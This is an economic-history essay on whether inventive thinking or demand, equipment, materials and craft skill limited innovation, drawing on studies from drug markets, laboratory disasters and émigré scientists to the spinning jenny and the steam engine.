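Schmookler argued that demand steers invention from one field to another and that a larger market raises the total amount of invention. He put the first claim clearly in *Economic Sources of Inventive Activity* (1962), writing that the market may affect "the allocation of inventive resources". Most of the estimates in the table fit both claims equally well.

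Suppose two fields each have 100 inventors who make one invention a year, and the market for the first field's inventions doubles. If the country has only 200 inventors and they divide themselves in proportion to the two markets, 133 work in the first field and 67 in the second, and they still make 200 inventions a year in total. If instead new people can become inventors, the first field grows to 200 inventors and the second stays at 100, so the total rises to 300 inventions a year.

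| | First field | Second field | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Inventors move | 133 | 67 | 2 | 200 |
| New inventors enter | 200 | 100 | 2 | 300 |

An economist who compares the two fields sees the ratio double in both cases and reports an elasticity of 1 in both. The comparison is useful as a natural experiment because it cancels out anything that affects all fields alike, but that includes the total number of inventors.

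Acemoglu and Linn's estimates compare categories of drug within the same period, so they cannot show whether larger markets increased the total number of new drugs or only shifted research between categories. Their theoretical model does predict a higher total, but only because it assumes that firms start new research as long as the expected profit exceeds the cost, and that a dollar always buys the same amount of research, so firms never run short of chemists. The $2.5 billion calculation by Dubois and colleagues has a similar problem. If firms moved chemists from arthritis to cancer, the extra revenue from cancer drugs led to one more cancer drug and, perhaps, one fewer for arthritis.

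Popp's measure is the share of all patents that went to energy technologies, so it could not detect a change in the total number of patents. The car study tracks both the technology that gained patents and the one that lost them. If a firm files three combustion-engine patents and one clean-technology patent, a 10 per cent rise in fuel prices adds 0.1 clean patents and removes 0.18 combustion patents, so its total falls slightly. The price rise shifted invention towards clean technology, with no sign of extra invention across the two groups, although the firm might have added patents elsewhere.

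Demand can also steer invention within a single industry. Cohen (1984), in *Technological Change as Historical Process*, quotes a 1936 trade journal on American paper mills. Between 1931 and 1935 sales fell, mills had spare capacity and none installed a new paper machine. The mills had little reason to make machines run faster, but publishers wanted better paper, so they concentrated on quality. Counting only inventions aimed at speed would have made demand-driven invention appear to collapse, when part of the effort had gone into quality.

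Testing the claim about totals requires counting invention in all fields, including those that inventors might have left. An earlier study by Schmookler did this for the United States from 1869 to 1938, and found that patent applications rose and fell with the employment of labour and other resources across the whole economy. Oerlemans (1998) reports later work by Geroski and Walters, who found that innovation between 1948 and 1983 moved with the business cycle and followed demand. Because these studies cover the whole economy, their results cannot be due to inventors moving between industries.

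Studies of booms and slumps have other weaknesses. They have no unaffected group for comparison, and a boom makes it easier to pay patent fees or to launch an invention that has been waiting for customers. If firms held back finished ideas during a slump and released them in the recovery, the number of recorded inventions would follow demand even if the amount of inventing never changed. A long boom also tends to coincide with population growth, which supplies more inventors as well as more customers. So there is strong evidence that demand steers invention, but the evidence that it raises the total is suggestive at best.

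Thinking was more of a limit if demand only moved inventors between fields than if it raised total invention. If inventors only moved, each field could respond strongly to its market while the country as a whole had a fixed amount of inventive talent. One per cent more inventors would then have meant more invention somewhere, while a richer market would only have changed the mix. If total invention rose, demand was drawing in people who would otherwise have done something else, or getting more work out of existing inventors. In that case the number of people able to invent was less of a limit, and a shortage of paying customers had left some of their ability unused.

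Demand also seems to have had less influence on the science that inventors draw on. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no effect on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D began, although the programme enlarged the market for drugs. A decade may be too short to see an effect, since scientists take years to change fields and governments pay for much of their work.

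Whether rising demand draws inventors from other fields or brings new people into invention probably depends largely on how much time firms have. A firm that faces a sudden rise in demand, as cotton machinery makers did in 1861, can only use people who are already trained. The drug firms in Acemoglu and Linn's study looked 10 to 20 years ahead, which is long enough for universities to train new chemists. They may have taken chemists from other fields at first and hired newcomers later, but counts of approved drugs don't distinguish between the two groups. A government that buys heavily in a new field, as the American military did with early chips, may also draw on existing researchers first and newcomers later.

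## Sudden losses and gains of researchers and equipment

A government that spends heavily in a field where every researcher is already busy tends to push up their pay, because most research spending goes on salaries and new researchers take years to train. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that scientists' pay in the United States rose with federal research spending, most clearly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work mattered to defence. He concluded that economists who measure research by the money spent on it may overstate the effect of government funding by 30 to 50 per cent.

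If a programme raises spending on research salaries by 10 per cent and hourly pay rises by 3 per cent, the money buys only 6.8 per cent more hours of work (1.10/1.03). Counting the extra spending as 10 per cent more research overstates the increase by almost half.

Rising pay is a sign that trained people were scarce, at least until universities could produce more of them. But Goolsbee studied salaries, not the price of equipment such as wind tunnels, which may also have risen. A scientist's pay also doesn't measure how much less research would be done without that scientist. To estimate that, economists have studied cases in which people or equipment were suddenly lost.

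### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

German universities lost researchers and equipment within 12 years. In April 1933, 67 days after the Nazis took power, the government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. It extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) count 93 chemists who lost their posts by 1941, or 17 per cent of chemistry professors and lecturers in the two countries. Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War.

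Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, treated the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany and the Allied bombing of its universities as two natural experiments on the same university system. Scientists were dismissed for their ancestry or politics, and bombers rarely targeted physics departments, so neither loss depended much on a department's productivity. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies) in the short run. The effect persisted in the long run and was largest for the loss of star scientists. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily.

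The short-run effects differ by a factor of four, which is roughly what we would expect from cost shares if departments spent about 80 per cent of their money on people. That is plausible for universities in the 1930s. So the immediate effects are no evidence that thinking held research back more than its share of costs would suggest.

The difference in duration is harder to interpret. A university could rebuild a lecture hall and buy new glassware within a few years, but its dismissed scientists had gone abroad. In earlier work on the same dismissals, cited by Moser and colleagues, Waldinger attributed the lasting decline to weaker scientists hired afterwards. The professors who stayed published about as much as before, although doctoral students in mathematics did worse. The long-run result therefore reflects how hard each input was to replace as well as how much research depended on it.

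### Laboratories after a disaster

Equipment can also be irreplaceable. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, searched news archives and official records for fires, floods, storms, technical failures and attacks by activists that destroyed laboratory property between 1980 and 2012. They excluded events with human casualties and those apparently caused by scientists' carelessness, which left 102 events that damaged laboratories headed by 244 scientists. They matched each of these scientists with one at another institution who had a similar field, career and publication record.

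After the disaster, the affected scientists published 16 per cent fewer papers than the scientists they were matched with, or about 0.6 fewer a year. The gap remained 16 to 20 years later. Highly cited papers fell most: output of papers in the top 5 per cent of their field by citations dropped by about 28 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for papers in the bottom half. Colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories were undamaged saw no decline, and scientists who lost less than $100,000 saw no measurable decline.

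Baruffaldi and Gaessler divided the laboratories' losses into two types. Generic capital is anything a supplier sells, from laboratory benches to sequencing machines. Specialised capital is what scientists develop themselves for a particular line of research, such as home-made instruments and engineered animals. When a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed two laboratories in 2002, the university put the damage at $4 million. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and might take as long to replace.

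The table converts their estimates into percentage changes in publications, weighted by the standing of the journals.

| What the laboratory lost | Change in output relative to matched scientists |
|---|---|
| Any physical capital | −18% |
| Generic capital only | −6% (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| At least some specialised capital | −24% |
| Some specialised capital, newer laboratory | −33% |
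| Some specialised capital, older laboratory | −16% |
| Only off-the-shelf equipment, oldest third of laboratories | +63% |

The last row is surprising, but insurers and universities often paid for replacements, so a scientist with 25-year-old equipment could end up with a modern laboratory. That row covers a few dozen laboratories at most, so I would not put much weight on the exact number.

Their explanation starts from the time it takes to make specialised capital. In their model, a scientist spends a fraction i of working time building it and the rest using it to produce results:

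new specialised capital per year = i × generic capital

research output per year = (1 − i) × A × K^β

Here K is the stock of specialised capital, A is how promising the research topic is, and β measures how much the topic depends on that stock. A scientist who loses K has to rebuild it with generic equipment that is now older and builds more slowly, so K never reaches the level it would have had without the loss. Scientists in older laboratories do better because their topic may have been nearly exhausted, and losing the old strains or instruments gives them a reason to move to a more promising topic. The affected scientists in older laboratories did start using more new keywords in their papers.

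In this model, doubling the time a scientist spends on specialised capital doubles the rate at which it is built. That may be right for a home-made instrument whose design is the difficult part. It describes a genetic strain poorly, because the organisms still need time to breed, however many people are thinking about them. Building a laboratory's specialised capital therefore takes both thinking and waiting. Far more thinking could have replaced the Santa Cruz strains quickly if most of the 14 years there were spent thinking, but it would have saved little time if most were spent breeding and testing. Baruffaldi and Gaessler measure the loss of specialised capital without separating the part that came from thinking from the part that came from waiting.

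Their comparison between types of capital is also weaker than their main result. The disasters were accidental, but the type of capital each scientist lost was not randomly assigned. Most scientists who lost specialised capital also lost generic capital, and more expensive disasters were somewhat more likely to destroy both. As they acknowledge, the age of a laboratory is also hard to separate from its head's seniority, funding and collaborators.

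The order of authors on the scientists' papers also suggests that lost equipment mattered more than stress or lost motivation. In most sciences the last author provides the laboratory, and the first author does most of the work. The scientists' last-author papers fell by 18 per cent, while their first-author papers did not fall. But their middle-author papers fell by 20 per cent, and middle authors have usually contributed less. Some scientists may have earned those places by sharing rare strains, though this is a guess.

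### Why the bombs did less lasting damage

Differences in the type of equipment lost explain most of the apparent conflict with Waldinger. The bombs destroyed buildings and any standard equipment in them. In the modern disasters, too, scientists who lost only generic capital recovered after about two years. The roughly 60 per cent of modern laboratories that lost some specialised capital account for nearly all of the lasting decline.

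The studies also differ because Waldinger followed departments, which can recover by hiring a new professor in a new subject, whereas Baruffaldi and Gaessler followed individual scientists, who cannot be replaced in the data by someone unaffected. Other laboratories may have made some of the discoveries that the affected scientists missed, in which case the field lost less than 16 per cent of their work.

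The period and field probably matter too. Waldinger's departments included mathematics, which needs little equipment, while the disasters mostly struck natural science, medicine, engineering and agriculture. Scientists in those fields also rely much more on expensive equipment now than they did during the Second World War. The German comparison of people with buildings may therefore understate how much equipment contributes to research now. The disaster study doesn't provide a better comparison, because Baruffaldi and Gaessler deliberately excluded events in which people were hurt and so can't compare losing scientists with losing equipment.

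### Access to mice

Scientists can also run short of materials while keeping their laboratories. *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) studies a 1989 fire at the Jackson Laboratory, the world's largest breeder of research mice. The fire killed about 400,000 mice and caused a shortage for biomedical researchers across North America. The shortage most harmed scientists who had no substitute for the missing strain, and it led those affected to take up topics that were new to them.

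Fiona Murray and colleagues studied a gain in access to research mice in *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on certain genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health, which funds most American academic medical research, made agreements with DuPont that gave academics easier and cheaper access to these mice. Murray and colleagues compared research using them with research using other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Easier access brought in researchers who had not worked with the mice before and led to a wider variety of research topics. Scientists kept creating new engineered mice at least as fast, even though patent holders had lost some control over such mice.

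Neither mouse study cleanly separates the effect of thinking from that of materials. The fire cut the supply of animals, while the agreements removed a legal and financial obstacle to using animals that already existed. But some researchers evidently had ideas for experiments with engineered mice and were waiting for acceptable terms. More thinking would not have helped them much, except perhaps by suggesting experiments that needed a different mouse.

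### Émigré chemists

Other countries gained some of the scientists Germany dismissed. Moser and colleagues identified 26 dismissed chemists who later worked in the United States, and examined how invention by Americans changed in those chemists' fields.

Moser and colleagues sorted American chemical patents from 1920 to 1970 by patent office class. Of the 166 classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held patents, 60 included a patent by an émigré. In those 60, patents by American inventors rose from an average of 149 per class per year before 1933 to 287 afterwards. In the other 106, they rose only from 218 to 249. After leaving out the émigrés' own patents and adjusting for the age of each class, patenting by foreigners and agreements between firms to share patents, they estimated that the émigrés' arrival added 75 patents per class per year, a rise of 31 per cent.

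The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when nobody was choosing a subject with an American career in mind. This estimate was higher, at 71 per cent. They think the first was too low because American employers, some of them openly antisemitic, kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The 71 per cent applies only to the classes that émigrés entered because dismissed chemists had already worked there, so it isn't an average for all 60.

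The increase came from newcomers. About 58 more inventors a year entered each émigré class than would otherwise have done so, and three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors already working in these fields did not become more productive, and those with more of their patents in émigré fields became slightly less likely to patent after 1933. Many of the émigrés' collaborators were also new to patenting, and the 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré went from eight patents in these classes before 1933 to 568 afterwards.

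This looks like an increase in total invention, which comparisons between drug markets could not detect. But the newcomers may have held patents outside the 166 classes, and some were presumably young chemists who would otherwise have gone into another field.

It is also hard to believe that 26 people caused an effect this large. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes is about 4,500 a year. Many patents fall into more than one class, but even if each was counted twice, there would be more than 80 extra American patents a year for every émigré professor. Only 13 of the 26 ever held an American patent.

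Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were the most visible part of a wider migration, and found 34 younger German chemists who also moved to the United States. The émigrés' influence may also have spread through several rounds of students and collaborators. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, since these classes were younger and started from a lower level. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue on its earlier trend, the estimates became much less precise and many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant. A few good chemists probably drew many Americans into their fields, but the 31 per cent does not measure the effect of adding one more thinker.

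### Soviet mathematicians

A similar migration had a less encouraging result. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of a study by the economists Borjas and Doran. The study, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose subjects did not.

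The Americans working in overlapping subjects published less after 1992. They became more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the lost American ones, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that total output had grown much.

One would expect extra thinkers to help most in mathematics, because they need little besides a job and space in journals. But Moser and colleagues suggest that both were more or less fixed in the short run when the newcomers arrived. If so, American mathematics in the 1990s was short of paid positions, not of people able to do the work. Counts of papers may miss part of the benefit, though, because journals with a fixed number of pages will publish the same number of papers even if the average paper gets better.

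Established researchers gained nothing measurable in either migration, but the migrations differed in whether more people could enter the field. A patent office grants every patent that qualifies, and companies such as Eastman Kodak, which hired émigré chemists, could pay more people to invent if they expected to sell the results. But a mathematics department with a fixed budget cannot hire one person without turning away another. The periods studied also differed. Moser and colleagues followed the fields they studied until 1970, long enough for students of the first émigrés to have their own careers.

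### From a tenth to a thousandfold

All of these studies estimate how a fairly small change affected one field or group of scientists over a few years or decades. Waldinger's figures, for example, are for a 10 per cent loss. The studies apply the marginal test to real laboratories, and they are about the best historical evidence we can get on that question.

But a marginal test can suggest that thinking was the main limit even where a thousand times more of it would achieve almost nothing. The battery laboratory, for example, produces 100 designs a year, and its workshop can test 110. If a tenth of the designers leave, improvements fall by 10 per cent, from ten to nine. If a bomb destroys a tenth of the workshop, it can still test 99 designs, and improvements fall by only 1 per cent. An economist would find that people mattered ten times as much as equipment, a wider gap than the one Waldinger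 found. Yet unlimited design work would add only one improvement a year.

The same problem arises when people and equipment can partly replace each other. If people account for 80 per cent of spending, the ceiling formula implies that losing 10 per cent of thinkers cuts research input by about 8 per cent, whether r is 0 or −1. But a thousandfold increase in thinkers multiplies research input by 251 if r is 0 and by 5 if r is −1. No study of German departments could measure output precisely enough to distinguish between these values of r.

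These shocks were also local. Scientists whose laboratories burned down bought new equipment from manufacturers that were operating normally, and one scientist sent DNA samples to an outside company until the new machines arrived. The émigré chemists joined an American economy that already had chemical plants, universities and customers. If cognitive labour rose a thousandfold everywhere, no unaffected part of the world could supply the extra instruments, specimens and test subjects.

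Finally, the professors dismissed in 1933 had trained students and run experiments by hand as well as contributing ideas. Waldinger's estimate of the effect of losing them would therefore overstate the effect of losing only their thinking. It might overstate or understate the effect of adding only thinking, depending on whether the laboratory's existing staff and equipment could carry out the extra ideas.

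## The British Industrial Revolution: wages, coal, skills and ideas

The British Industrial Revolution, the spread of machine spinning, coke-smelted iron and steam power from about 1760, lets historians compare whole countries over a century, whereas laboratory fires and dismissals changed one input by a small amount in a few places. In the 1750s Britain and France each spun a few million pounds of cotton a year, and Bengal spun about 85 million. Yet three Lancashire men invented the machines that transformed the trade, the jenny, the water frame and the mule, within about 15 years. Allen thinks British prices explain this and Mokyr thinks British knowledge and skill do, but each explanation fits one case well and another badly.

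### When a spinning jenny paid for itself

A hand spinner pulled out loose cotton with one hand and twisted it on a single spindle. James Hargreaves, an illiterate hand-loom weaver, began building the spinning jenny in about 1764. One wheel turned a whole row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps replaced the spinner's fingers. One woman could now make 12 threads at once, and soon 24.

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated whether a woman who spun at home would have gained by buying one. He assumed that she worked the equivalent of 100 full days a year, that the jenny tripled her output per hour, and that it lasted ten years. Making the same yarn in a third of the time saved her 67 days a year. The rate of return is the interest rate r at which ten years of savings just repay the price:

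price of jenny = sum over ten years of (daily wage × days saved − maintenance) / (1 + r)^t

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a 24-spindle jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| A full day's wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days of wages needed to buy it | 134 | 311 |
| Value of 67 days saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance each year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
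| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments paid about 15 per cent, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. When Allen varied his assumptions about hours worked and the gain in output, the English return stayed between 12 and 59 per cent, while the French return reached 15 per cent in only one case out of nine. For India he estimated −5.2 per cent, using an index of capital costs because he had no Indian price for a jenny. Adoption fits these estimates, with British spinners reportedly using about 20,000 jennies by 1788 and France having about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-aided factories. French spinners could have bought one, since a government inspector had brought a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and had it copied.

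Allen stresses wages, but the price of the machine affected the return on a jenny at least as much. Two sous were worth about a penny, so a French jenny cost two thirds more than an English one. If French spinners could have bought one at the English price, their return would have been about 22 per cent, which would have made it worth buying. If they had earned the English wage but still paid the French price, their return would have been just under 15 per cent. Machines are expensive where few people can build them, so Allen's calculation supports his explanation based on wages, but it also gives some support to one based on mechanical skill. Both prices are rough, because Allen halved the price of a larger workshop model to get them.

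### Who pays for development

Allen puts the one-time cost of developing the jenny at no more than £500. Hargreaves seems to have spent about three years on it, supported by a local merchant, Robert Peel, and Allen values his time at no more than £50 a year. The rest of the £500 is a generous allowance for materials and perhaps an assistant. After a 15 per cent return on the purchase price, each English jenny left its owner about 14 shillings a year, so a thousand jennies would have repaid the £500 in about nine months. Each French jenny lost money, so no number of them could have repaid the development cost. Allen concludes that developing the jenny made sense only in England.

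The size of the market matters as well as the gain per machine. The Dutch also had high wages, but they had no cotton industry across which to spread the cost of developing machines. Allen's theory is therefore a form of demand-pull as well as induced innovation. British machine makers' response to the cotton shortage of the 1860s followed the same logic.

The theory explains adoption better than invention. Mobs broke Hargreaves's jennies, and his lawyer advised him that his patent would fail because he had sold machines before applying for it. He received very little of the benefit that was supposed to justify the expense. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt tried to spin cotton with rollers in the 1740s, in the same high-wage country, and reportedly lost at least £50,000. Arkwright's backers later spent about £13,000 on the same principle and succeeded. The prospect of profit explains why people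 funded both attempts, but not why only the later one worked.

### Spreading the cost over more yarn

Allen's first calculation assumes that a spinner whose machine triples her hourly output works a third as many hours. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) objected in *Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* that she would more plausibly have worked the same hours and sold three times as much yarn. If she did, and the price of yarn stayed the same, Allen's figures give returns of about 139 per cent in England and 54 per cent in France.

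This is because the jenny costs the same whether it runs for 33 days or 100. The next table gives the cost of a pound of yarn, assuming that a hand spinner made a pound a day and that buyers of jennies wanted a 15 per cent return.

| Cost of spinning a pound of yarn | Wheel | Jenny used 33 days a year | Jenny used 100 days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (pence) | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| France (sous) | 9.0 | 11.4 | 5.8 |

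In England the jenny is profitable whether or not the spinner keeps it busy, but in France it is profitable only if the spinner does. Allen (2011) took up the objection in *The Spinning Jenny*, and he later conceded that the constant-hours case is more realistic. He then pointed out that spinning was only part of the job. By his estimate, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days, with one day for spinning and the rest for cleaning, carding (combing the fibres into a loose strand) and reeling. Tripling the speed of spinning cuts the total to 1.40 days, so output rises by about 48 per cent instead of 200. If one household did every step itself, working 100 days a year, the jenny would return roughly 22 per cent in England and would never repay its price in France.

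Carding was the slow step, so it limited the value of a faster spindle, as in Amdahl's law. This restores Allen's result only if the household did its own carding and valued that time at a full wage. A spinner who bought carded cotton, or whose young children prepared it, would have been closer to the Italian calculation.

### What spinners earned

Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider argued in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that the high-wage economy did not include spinners. They collected some 2,500 records of pay from merchants' accounts, workhouses, spinning schools and contemporary writers, and found that most hand spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day, far below the 8 pence in Allen's series for the mid-eighteenth century. Spinners' output was also low, at about 2.5 pounds of yarn a week. Historians had relied on writers such as Arthur Young, who reported higher earnings than the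 account books show.

Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that 8 pence was what a good spinner earned working full time. A typical woman, he said, spun for 40 per cent of full time and earned about 3.2 pence, close to what the new records show. He added that many of the records came from charities and schools, whose workers were there because they could not support themselves or had not yet learned to spin.

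They also disagree about how much yarn a full-time spinner could make in a day. Allen used Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade, which puts the cost of spinning in 1760 at 9 pence a pound. He divided this by a female servant's wage and got about 1.1 days per pound, or 0.9 pounds a day. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, noticed that Guest also says a weaver needed three adults to prepare and spin 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days. If half of this labour was spinning, a spinner made 0.57 pounds a day. They also cite Thomas Jefferson's records of enslaved women on his farm, who spun about half a pound of cotton in a day of constant work.

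The dispute over pay weakens the English side of the jenny calculation less than it appears to, because the return depends on a spinner's yearly earnings. Allen's spinner earns 625 pence, from 100 days at 6.25 pence. A woman who earned 3.5 pence on each of 250 days would have earned 875 pence, and so would have gained more from a jenny. The calculation is weaker on the French side. Humphries and Schneider believe that many spinners were poor and worked long days whenever they could get fibre. If Frenchwomen did the same, even Allen's original method makes the jenny worth buying in France once a spinner worked about 140 full days a year. Allen's figure for French wages comes from Young's travels, and nobody can settle the matter without records of what French merchants paid.

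The new evidence most weakens Allen's account of timing. For a merchant who paid by the pound, the incentive to mechanise depended on the piece rate, not on how long a spinner took. Humphries and Schneider enlarged their data to about 4,300 observations and found no significant trend in piece rates and no jump around 1760. Allen had earlier published a series in which spinners' earnings peaked at 12 pence a day at about the time of the inventions, but he has since left that figure out, and without it his series is flat from 1750 to 1779. He also argues that machine spinning became much more profitable in the late seventeenth century. That could explain why nobody succeeded in 1600, but not why the jenny came 60 years or more after the rise in profitability.

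Humphries and Schneider suggest a different motive. Adults found the early jenny awkward to work, but a writer of the time was amazed at how well children of nine to twelve managed it. The machine may have been profitable because it let children produce as much as women. Allen replies that cheap labour normally discourages labour-saving machines, and that if it encouraged them, India would have industrialised first. He is right about machines that save women's labour, but an employer who could replace women with children could gain even where women's wages were low.

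### Knowing and making

Mokyr's account begins with useful knowledge, which *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) divides into propositional knowledge, about how nature behaves, and prescriptive knowledge, the instructions for doing something. A brewer may be able to follow a recipe without knowing why it works, but he will have little idea how to fix it when it fails or how to adapt it. The more a society knows about why its techniques work, the further it can extend them, and working techniques in turn give scientists new things to explain. Mokyr argues that in the eighteenth century, encyclopaedias, lectures and local societies made it much easier for scholars and people who made things to learn what the other group knew. He calls this movement the Industrial Enlightenment.

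Bleachers used to whiten cloth by leaving it in fields for months. In 1785 the French chemist Claude Berthollet found that chlorine did the same job quickly, and he showed the process to the steam engineer James Watt when Watt visited Paris. Watt passed it on to his father-in-law, a Glasgow bleacher. British and French chemists both knew how to bleach with chlorine, but British bleachers turned it into an industry sooner.

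Hargreaves does not fit this account well. As Allen points out, the spinning jenny owed nothing to science, its inventor could not read, and the man who paid for it was a small farmer and cloth merchant. Mokyr's emphasis on knowledge explains chemicals and, in part, steam engines much better than early spinning machines. But Hargreaves, a weaver who had already built several devices for carding cotton, also had some useful knowledge, of a kind better learned in workshops than from books.

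Mokyr gave workshops a larger role in later work with Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda. In *Precocious Albion* (2014) they argue that British workers were better fed and better trained than continental ones, so their high wages partly reflected high output. An employer who pays 40 per cent more for a worker who produces 40 per cent more has no extra reason to buy a machine. To the extent that they are right, Allen's wage gap overstates the incentive to save labour, and the skill that caused part of the gap made machines easier to build and repair.

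### Counties that industrialised

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) tested these ideas within England in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. English counties shared one government, one patent law and one scientific culture, but developed very differently between the 1760s and the 1830s. Kelly and colleagues used regressions to relate each county's growth to its initial conditions, including wages, mechanical skill, literacy, banks and distance from coal. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skill high. Literacy, banks and coal explained little. Real wages then rose sharply in the industrial north and fell in the previously richer south.

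The result refutes any claim that expensive labour drew machinery to particular parts of England, but it bears less directly on Allen's comparison of countries. If a jenny is used for 100 days a year, capital and maintenance cost about 0.8 pence per pound of yarn. In a county where a spinner earns 6 pence a day, the jenny cuts the cost of a pound from 6 pence to 2.8. In a county where she earns 4 pence, it cuts the cost from 4 pence to 2.2. The saving is larger in the first county, so a spinner there has more reason to switch from the wheel. But yarn is cheaper to make in the second, so a manufacturer who has already decided to use jennies will set up there. High wages could therefore have made the machine worth developing in Britain while low wages drew it to Lancashire.

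England has only about forty counties, and the northern ones had several things in common besides low wages and good mechanics. The weak result for coal is also hard to interpret. Early cotton mills ran on water power, so coal could hardly have mattered much to them. And if cheap coal had attracted metalworkers to a county long before 1760, the regression would attribute part of coal's effect to their skill. The literacy finding is less open to these objections, and it suggests that widespread literacy mattered much less than having skilled mechanics nearby.

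### Is craft skill a kind of thinking?

Whether the county study supports the view that thinking was the limit depends on how one classifies the work of millwrights, the craftsmen who designed, built and repaired mills. Much of it was cognitive labour, such as working out gear ratios, planning layouts and diagnosing a shaking machine by ear. The rest required accuracy of hand and eye, which took years of practice at filing and fitting metal. A better designer could have given millwrights better drawings, but could not have shortened that training much.

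From 1719 until 1824 British law forbade skilled artisans to work abroad, on the view that a rival country needed the artisans themselves, not only machines. The French government agreed and recruited English mechanics as well as buying models. The French cotton mills that floundered had a similar problem, because they had bought the machines but lacked organising experience.

I would count the diagnosis and design that craftsmen did as cognitive labour, and treat trained hands as a separate input that took years to produce. A thousand extra mathematicians in Lancashire in 1750 would have helped with diagnosis and design but done almost nothing to supply trained hands. Skill therefore limited what thinking could achieve, although skill itself consisted partly of thinking.

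### Steam: four waits and what ended them

The steam engine has a longer record, because engineers worked on it for more than a century. Its principle came from science. Air presses on everything at about 15 pounds per square inch, and experimenters in the 1640s and 1650s showed that this pressure could do work if someone made a vacuum. In 1690 Denis Papin, a French Protestant living in Germany, condensed steam in a small cylinder so that air pressure drove the piston down.

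Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, turned this into a pump. Steam filled the cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which raised the pump rods at the other end of a beam. His first well-documented engine drained a coal mine near Dudley in 1712, 22 years after Papin's demonstration. Newcomen had worked on it for a decade or more. His workshop trials ended the delay, and the owners of flooded mines became his customers.

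Newcomen's engine wasted most of its steam. The jet of water that condensed the steam on each stroke also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat the metal. James Watt, an instrument maker, came across the problem in 1763–64 when Glasgow University asked him to repair a model of the engine. In 1765, 53 years after the Dudley engine, he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold.

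This delay looks more like a shortage of thought than any other in this history, because the idea needed no new material. But coal prices also discouraged people from looking for it. If an engine burned 1,000 tons of coal a year, a better one that saved two thirds of that would save £167 a year at a pit where coal was worth 5 shillings a ton. In Cornwall, where tin and copper mines had to ship coal from Wales, it might save £667 at 20 shillings a ton. Most early engines stood at collieries and burned coal too poor to sell. Allen argues that cheap coal made Newcomen's engine worth building, but it also made improving the engine less urgent.

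Watt's idea then took 11 years to reach a paying customer, and the causes are unusually clear. Newcomen had sealed the gap around his piston with a layer of water, but Watt could not do this because the water would cool the cylinder. He needed a piston that fitted closely in a cylinder several feet long, and the founders of the 1760s could not bore such a cylinder accurately enough. He also ran out of money. His first backer, John Roebuck, could not pay for the work and went bankrupt in 1773, and Watt spent much of the period surveying canals to support his family.

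Matthew Boulton and John Wilkinson ended the wait. Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, took over Roebuck's share and in 1775 helped Watt persuade Parliament to extend the patent to 1800. Wilkinson, an ironmaster, had patented a way of boring cannon in 1774 and then built a machine for boring cylinders, with a cutting bar supported at both ends to keep it from wandering. By Boulton's account, its error over a 50-inch cylinder was no more than the thickness of an old shilling. Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776, and one blew air into Wilkinson's furnace.

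More thinking about condensers in the 1720s would therefore have run into the same obstacle. Wilkinson's machine was also an invention, so an eighteenth-century engineer could have thought of it sooner, but Wilkinson developed it in a business that governments had funded by buying cannon.

The last delay in improving the steam engine came after Watt's success. Boulton and Watt charged customers a third of the value of the coal their engines saved. These terms suited Cornwall, where mine owners soon replaced nearly all their Newcomen engines. But the owners resented the payments, and Watt used his patent against local engineers who tried to improve on his design. After the patent expired in 1800 and the firm's agents left, the Cornish engines at first performed worse. In 1811 Joel Lean, a mine manager, began publishing monthly reports of how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal.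 Engineers could now see whose engine was best, and they usually shared their designs instead of patenting them. Average performance roughly tripled over the next three decades, helped by Richard Trevithick's and Arthur Woolf's use of high-pressure steam.

| Wait | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Papin's cylinder to Newcomen's engine, 1690–1712 | 22 years | Workshop trials, with flooded mines as customers |
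| Newcomen's engine to the separate condenser, 1712–1765 | 53 years | Watt's idea |
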